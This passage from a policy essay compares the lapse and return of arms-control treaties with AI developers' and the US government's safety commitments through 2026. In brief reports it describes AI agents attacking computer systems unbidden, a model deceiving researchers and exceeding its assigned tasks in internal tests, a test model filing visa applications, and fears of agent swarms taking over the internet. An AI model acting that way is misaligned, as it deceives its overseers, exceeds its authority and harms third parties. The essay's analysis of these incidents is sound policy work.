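To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The three signatories later exploded about 1,200 more devices underground. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban because it removed the most visible part of the problem. Restoring the easy part of a rule may therefore make the rest harder to restore.

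Negotiators completed a full ban on nuclear testing only in 1996. It is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Yet as of October 2025, no country had tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in 2017, so a rule can evidently work for years without legal force.

The history of testing also suggests that restraint by one rival sometimes encourages restraint by another, but not reliably. The Soviet Union announced a halt before the US did on three occasions. In 1958 the US agreed to join within five months, and in 1992 it stopped about a year after the Soviets had. But when the Soviet Union stopped in August 1985, the US kept testing, and the Soviets gave that as their reason for resuming in February 1987, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Violations don't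 always spread either. When France broke its own moratorium in 1995, neither the US nor Russia copied it, and France stopped for good after six tests.

### Missiles with several warheads

The first limits on long-range missiles also left out missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The US began testing these missiles, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), in 1968. A ban on test flights would have been fairly easy to verify, since each side could observe the other's flights and neither would have relied on such a missile without testing it. Michael Krepon, an arms control scholar, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the main obstacle was hard-liners in both capitals who wanted to be free to build these weapons, rather than verification.

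The SALT I agreement, signed in 1972, limited the number of missile launchers but not warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts that Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out would divert the race into whatever the agreement still permitted. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, expected the American lead in warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700, to last. But the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can be aimed at separate targets) in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

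By then a ban would have required both sides to give up weapons they had already paid for. SALT II, signed in 1979, only capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads at 1,320. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it never entered into force, and President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations. Limits returned in 1991, when the two countries signed START I, which required cuts to their strategic forces and inspections to verify them.

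START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022) explains that it never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996 and Russia ratified it in 2000. Russia had made START II conditional on the survival of an older treaty that limited missile defenses. The US left that older treaty on June 13, 2002, and Russia declared START II void the next day.

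Multiple-warhead missiles proved less permanent than this history might suggest. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles now carry a single warhead each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), although no treaty ever required it. Russia has kept multiple warheads on many of its own. The United States could easily reverse its change, since about half of its 400 missiles could carry three warheads. The US Air Force says it is prepared to add the extra warheads if ordered, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

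### The naval treaties

In the Washington treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The three largest navies accepted tonnage limits in the ratio 5:5:3 and scrapped dozens of ships they had built or begun to build. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them. The three largest navies closed this gap only eight years later, in the London treaty of 1930.

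Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of talks on a successor in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. The US, Britain and France then signed a weaker treaty, which capped the size of each ship but not of the fleet. A clause let members exceed the cap if outsiders did, and in 1938 they used it to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

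Nobody restored the naval limits, but we can't infer hysteresis from this, because conditions never returned to those of 1922 while the limits still mattered. The rivalry that ended them grew into a war, and by 1945 Japan had no navy to limit.

### Departures since 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that a state would be more willing to attack if it felt protected. When the US withdrew in 2002, it had almost no such defenses. President George W. Bush wanted them against countries such as North Korea, and by 2010 the US had about 30 interceptors in place.

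The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further than most agreements by abolishing a whole class of weapon. Inspectors watched the US and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 ground-launched missiles. The US withdrew in August 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a missile that broke the treaty and that China, which had never joined, was free to build as many as it liked. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the US did, but ended that pledge in August 2025.

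American law makes it easier to leave a treaty than to return to one. Presidents left both treaties without a Senate vote, but a new treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty failed in the Senate in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. This is a downward ratchet like the one in the Congressional Review Act, and it would exist even if relations with Russia were excellent.

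New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Russia still stayed roughly within the limits, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the US gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the treaty's expiry did not start an arms race, because Russia had stopped implementing it years earlier (remarks reprinted by the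 National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

The US and Russia now each want more than New START gave them. The US wants an agreement that also includes China and covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia has said that talks would have to include France and Britain, and that it wants far-reaching changes in American policy toward it. The threshold for restoring the treaty therefore looks higher than the threshold for holding it, since both countries lived for years with a treaty that met none of these demands. But China has been expanding its arsenal quickly, so the US might want different terms even if New START had never lapsed.

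The treaty's end may create other obstacles to renewing it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US has cut funding for the offices that would carry out a new agreement. It also estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals. Some steps would take years, but the US could load bombers within days or weeks. If either country expands its arsenal, a new treaty with the old limits would require it to remove warheads it had only just deployed.

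In February, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the US did. By May, France, Britain and the US had all decided to increase their arsenals, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). On November 19, the leaders of the US, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Just before the meeting, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had said that such a commitment would be a significant outcome if it came with clear instructions to officials. But in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball pointed out that these countries had held a similar dialogue with France and Britain since 2010 without tangible results. At the end of 2026, no limits on long-range nuclear forces were in force and nobody was negotiating new ones.

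The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines has many more members, with about 160 remaining after five withdrew. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals had all taken effect by February 2026. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012, but mines are cheap to replace. The value of a mine depends mainly on a country's own neighbors, so one member's departure gives most of the others little reason to follow. Similarly, in the compliance model, some compliers drop out when costs vary widely, but compliance does not collapse. We can't yet say whether the five will rejoin, because the threat that made them leave has not eased.

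### What decided whether restraint returned

In one other case, arms limits returned after lapsing. START I expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it 14 months later. Negotiators were already working on the new treaty when START I expired.

| Restraint that ended | States needed for a return | Could they verify it without inspectors? | Did restraint return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1936 | At least 3 | Mostly | No |
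| Test moratorium, 1961 | 3 | Only above ground | Yes, above ground, in 1963 |
| SALT II limits, 1986 | 2 | Mostly | Yes, in 1991 |
| Anti-missile treaty, 2002 | 2 | Mostly | No |
| START I, 2009 | 2 | Mostly | Yes, in 2011 |
| Intermediate-range treaty, 2019 | 2, or 3 if the US insists on China | Partly | No |
| New START, 2026 | 2, or 3 if the US insists on China | Partly | Not by December 2026 |

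Verification explains the form that restraint took better than it explains whether restraint returned. In 1963, what could be verified determined which tests the treaty banned. But limits on missile defenses have not been restored, even though the defenses were easy enough to observe.

The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, but a crisis was not essential to arms control, since no comparable scare came just before START I in 1991 or New START in 2010. Whether states had already deployed the weapon also does not seem decisive. START I removed thousands of deployed warheads, while the US withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty before it had much of a missile defense to protect. Deployment probably makes an agreement harder to reach rather than impossible.

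The number of parties may matter more. Every successful return required only two or three governments, and American demands to include China have complicated the two most recent cases. But the anti-missile treaty also had only two parties, and it still ended.

Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving during all three returns, and this is the main thing the returns have in common. The simplest explanation of the whole record is that states restrain themselves only as long as they get along, which doesn't require hysteresis. Most of the recent losses fall under "conditions never returned."

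The nearest thing to a test came in 2009 and 2010, when the two countries tried to repair their relations. They renewed the limits on long-range weapons, but the US refused to accept new limits on missile defense. By then it had interceptors, military units to operate them and contractors to build more. We would expect this if the treaty's end had created groups opposed to restoring the limits, as in Coate and Morris's model. However, North Korea had tested two nuclear devices since 2002, which also strengthened the case for missile defense, independently of the treaty's end.

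### Does the analogy hold for AI?

Some scholars reject the comparison between AI and arms races. Heather Roff argued in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that AI is not a weapon, and that talk of an arms race could itself make countries more hostile. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race and that AI is a general-purpose technology. But he also worried that countries will cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race. Smith's review records doubts about arms race theory even for ordinary weapons. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, for example, thought that countries armed mainly for internal reasons rather than in reaction to rivals.

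These objections are strongest against predictions about AI that rely on Richardson's equations. They are weaker against the comparison of agreements, because competitive pressure can undermine a promise whether or not anyone calls the competition an arms race.

A more practical difference is that private companies develop AI. To stop nuclear tests, a government only had to give orders to its own laboratories and armed forces. Under a treaty on AI, governments would have to make companies comply. This is difficult, but the Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. International inspectors visit private chemical plants under the convention, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. AI companies would also be under commercial pressure, because delaying a model can cost its developer revenue every day, whereas a nuclear test costs money and earns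 none.

Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. An inspector can watch a crew cut a missile in half, but an inspector who watches a developer delete a model's weights can't be sure that no copy remains. Advances in AI capabilities may therefore be harder to reverse than weapons buildups were. Rules about conduct, such as a requirement to test models before release, should be easier to restore than limits on what a developer or state may possess, because a developer can resume tests without permanently giving anything up. Similarly, the superpowers could stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere while keeping their warheads.

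Verification may be the hardest problem. Training a large AI model is like testing a bomb underground in the early 1960s, in that outsiders may notice the activity but can't easily tell what it is. A large data center is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity, but neither fact reveals what the computers are doing. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that satellites and other remote sensors could replace some inspections of missiles and bombers. But sensors that can count silos can't detect whether a developer is testing a model properly.

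The history of partial arms control agreements suggests that if governments regulate only what they can observe, competition will shift to unregulated activities. For example, a rule that covered only public releases could encourage AI developers to do more with models they keep private. Such a rule might still be worth having, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was because it reduced people's exposure to radioactive fallout. But governments would need to keep pressing for broader rules after the most visible danger had gone. After the 1963 treaty, they took 33 years to agree on a ban that included underground nuclear tests.

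## What happened to AI companies' safety commitments

Most early rules for developing frontier AI were promises that the developers wrote themselves. The best-documented example is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023, it promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed the promise in February 2026, and nine months later it announced that it was delaying training a new model anyway.

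### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each one. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause. The policy defined the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards in detail, including filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, but left later levels largely undefined.

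Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces them through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

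Anthropic also made smaller changes before 2026. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to hurry. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. Other revisions strengthened the policy in some respects by adding thresholds and reports.

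### Why Anthropic removed the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too uncertain to persuade them.

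Governments had meanwhile turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible."

These reasons rest on an argument about rivals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still makes. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore removed the promise because of pressure it expected, not pressure that had already made the promise too burdensome. The compliance model leaves out this kind of foresight, since its developers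 respond only to what others are doing now. Developers that look ahead could abandon a rule well before competitive pressure reaches the level at which the model predicts a collapse.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) stated on the policy's web page that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 not to have reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

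Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It moved protection against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced risk reports, due every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally. A new roadmap sets out public goals for safety that Anthropic describes as nonbinding.

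### Was the promise worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to support it. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

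They also describe what the company gave up. Because of the promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report in which the company finds high risk and then justifies the release will not have that effect. Anthropic had also let people believe that the promise was firmer than it was, and some of them now trust its other commitments less.

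The defense of the February 2026 rewrite depends heavily on a guess that Anthropic would not have paused under the old policy. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely. If they are right, the rule had already mostly failed and the rewrite only made this visible. Otherwise, Anthropic gave up a rule that would have worked. The promise to pause doesn't seem to have been tested in a case where keeping it would have seriously hurt Anthropic's business, so there is no record to show whether the company would have kept it.

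Revisions since then have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it began requiring that at least 200 employees receive the fully unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

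Version 3.0 also introduced commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automating AI research. It considers the threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What ends or prevents the duty |
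|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model and clearly no rival will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Loss of its lead |
| All rivals that have or will soon have such a model can show strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary | One such rival with weak or unproven safeguards |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | A much higher cost for Anthropic |

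If Anthropic were three months ahead, the first commitment could delay it by roughly three months at most, and a reckless rival could shorten that delay by hurrying. The second commitment depends on the least careful competitor, as in a minimum-effort game. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of showing convincing safeguards, the chance that all four would do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

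Neither commitment applies if two developers are close together and the rival's safeguards are weak, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals had none. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches would give similar results if everyone could see what rivals were doing, but developers keep much of their security and testing secret, so the evidence is often unclear. When it is, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas before the strict ones did.

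Conditional promises can also produce the mutual support that the compliance model assumes. Imagine two developers that each promise strict safeguards as long as there is strong evidence that the other has them. Both promises bind while both developers are strict. If one lapses, the other is released, and once both are lax, each can wait for the other to resume first. They could resume together, but the wording of the promises has made both the strict and the lax state stable, even if neither developer's costs have changed.

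Other companies have written similar conditions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far safeguards can be relaxed, but the least careful developer still influences how far the others may go. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracked.

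Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one developer adopts them. Meta's framework of the same month based its requirements partly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could lower the requirements for Meta's own model even if Meta didn't change its policy.

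Policies have also become stricter. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate large numbers of people. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and finished it in August.

Companies can prompt rivals to strengthen their safety commitments without any clause to that effect. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the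 Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that a company that leads in order to set an example also makes the others race faster. Imitation can also weaken commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use version 3.0 as an excuse to loosen them, without adopting its reports.

### The partial return of restraint

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take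 over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The accompanying proposals required companies or governments to act together. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has endorsed the idea for the industry.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after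 training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These steps probably have little effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more. If companies kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60 to 90 days, the corresponding delays are about two months and three and a half to five months. These are medians from a speculative model with very wide ranges.

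In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation. If six generations of models remain before humans lose control, waits of 14 days would gain 84 days in total. Häggström thinks that a company on course for such an outcome should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait alone. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

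More fundamentally, outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic has bound itself to do. The old promise specified which thresholds would require safeguards and what would happen without them. Amodei's account of the delay gives a minimum length and a purpose, but no test for when security and alignment are good enough to resume. The 14-day wait is explicitly an experiment, and Amodei describes the voluntary steps as ones Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time." Anthropic can change even its formal policy with only the approval of its own board, after consulting the trust.

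In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a training run and be using the pause for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The embedded evaluators might also notice. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that these evaluators are a poor equivalent of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, because a bank that ignores its supervisor faces serious penalties.

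Nonbinding goals sometimes get results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, about three months before its target date. But a goal is easier to reach early when it doesn't require the company to hold back a product.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,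 and accessed apps*).

This case is better described as a standard holding than as one being restored, since OpenAI had not publicly given up testing models before release. The standard held while the company was releasing models very quickly. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Those launches also made restraint easier, because customers already had a recent model to use. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is good evidence that competition doesn't always override a company's own safety tests, but not that a company would accept a long delay if it had nothing else to sell.

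### Less pressure or more fear?

Competitive pressure doesn't appear to have fallen much between February and November 2026. Amodei described the six-week delay as substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also acquired public shareholders. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company debuted on the stock market on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest share sale ever. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

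Some of the pressure on Anthropic may still have eased. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader risks less by waiting. A commenter on LessWrong thought that Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made it harder to train on the output of their models. The commenter also thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. Investors didn't react badly to the delay either. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

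The rise in perceived danger is much clearer. Both of Amodei's reasons in September were about danger, and OpenAI shelved its model because of what the tests found. In the compliance model, a company's fear of its own AI model acts like stronger enforcement, because it makes caution worthwhile whatever rivals do. Conditions therefore went beyond their pre-February state in one respect, perceived danger, and cautious behavior returned without the binding promise. This is consistent with a restoring threshold above the holding threshold, but also with a company that has no hysteresis and becomes more careful whenever it is more frightened.

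*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, a model that crossed such a threshold would have needed stronger safeguards before training or release could continue. Under the new one, Anthropic plans to log and analyze all critical development work, test its models' alignment more systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic based its decision on models it expects to build and doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has crossed the threshold.

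The commitment to delay while in the lead probably didn't apply either. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to show when rivals are a few months behind. Amodei presented the delay as a choice, and in the policy in force since July, Anthropic still says that it cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations.

Anthropic says it hasn't restored its promise to pause because it might have to keep it while its rivals carry on. Sunk costs don't explain the promise's absence, because restoring it would take only a few sentences in a policy that the company revised four times between April and July, with nothing new to build and no new staff. Sunk costs may have helped Anthropic's ASL-3 protections survive, since those took years of work.

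## What happened to governments' AI rules

Governments have also loosened AI safety rules and then brought some of them back. The clearest example is the United States, where Donald Trump revoked the main federal rule on frontier AI in January 2025 and restored parts of it in 2026. The European Union kept its law but postponed some of its most demanding duties.

### The order of October 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order, published by GovInfo, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, who held the model's weights, how the training and weights were protected from attack, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers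 try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense.

The law firm Covington (2023) pointed out that the duties might not affect most AI systems. Companies that were affected didn't have to pass a test or hand over a model, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department collected information from leading developers in early 2024 and proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports that September, but never completed it.

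Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. CIO Dive reported that he called the requirement to submit safety test results overly burdensome. The federal AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before release.

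### Voluntary tests return

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. In early May, the Center announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release (Fortune, 2026).

Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models, a period some of his advisers and several technology executives thought too long. He called off the signing, saying the order might make American companies lose their lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 cut the review to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

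Under the June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out any mandatory license, according to Tech Policy Press, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves new drugs.

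The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) judges that the June order goes further than Biden's, which never asked developers for the models themselves. Developers are free to refuse the June order's requests, however. An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. As of July, he had not invoked the Defense Production Act, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

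The June order also covers fewer subjects than Biden's, which asked for test results on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself, as well as on hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety to security, and warns that the new review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

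### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

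The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also concluded, in three opinions published since 2009, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

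The department let selected partners use Mythos again on June 26 and ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. OpenAI meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it widely in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The White House said it neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. In the compliance model, the June action raised enforcement even though the written rule carried no penalty. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and that the government's existing quarrel with Anthropic made its motives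 hard to judge.

### An accord, a reporting duty and some deadlines

On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the findings. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time." Trump called it "morally binding," and the same day he promised never to stifle the technology. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

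On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but named no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

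The task force met on October 15 and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The White House said the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In early December, the six companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

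### What came back and how long it took

The table counts completed months from the revocation on January 20, 2025.

| Federal measure | Under the October 2023 order | In December 2026 | Months until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training plans and the security of weights | Mandatory above a published threshold | No published requirement | Not returned |
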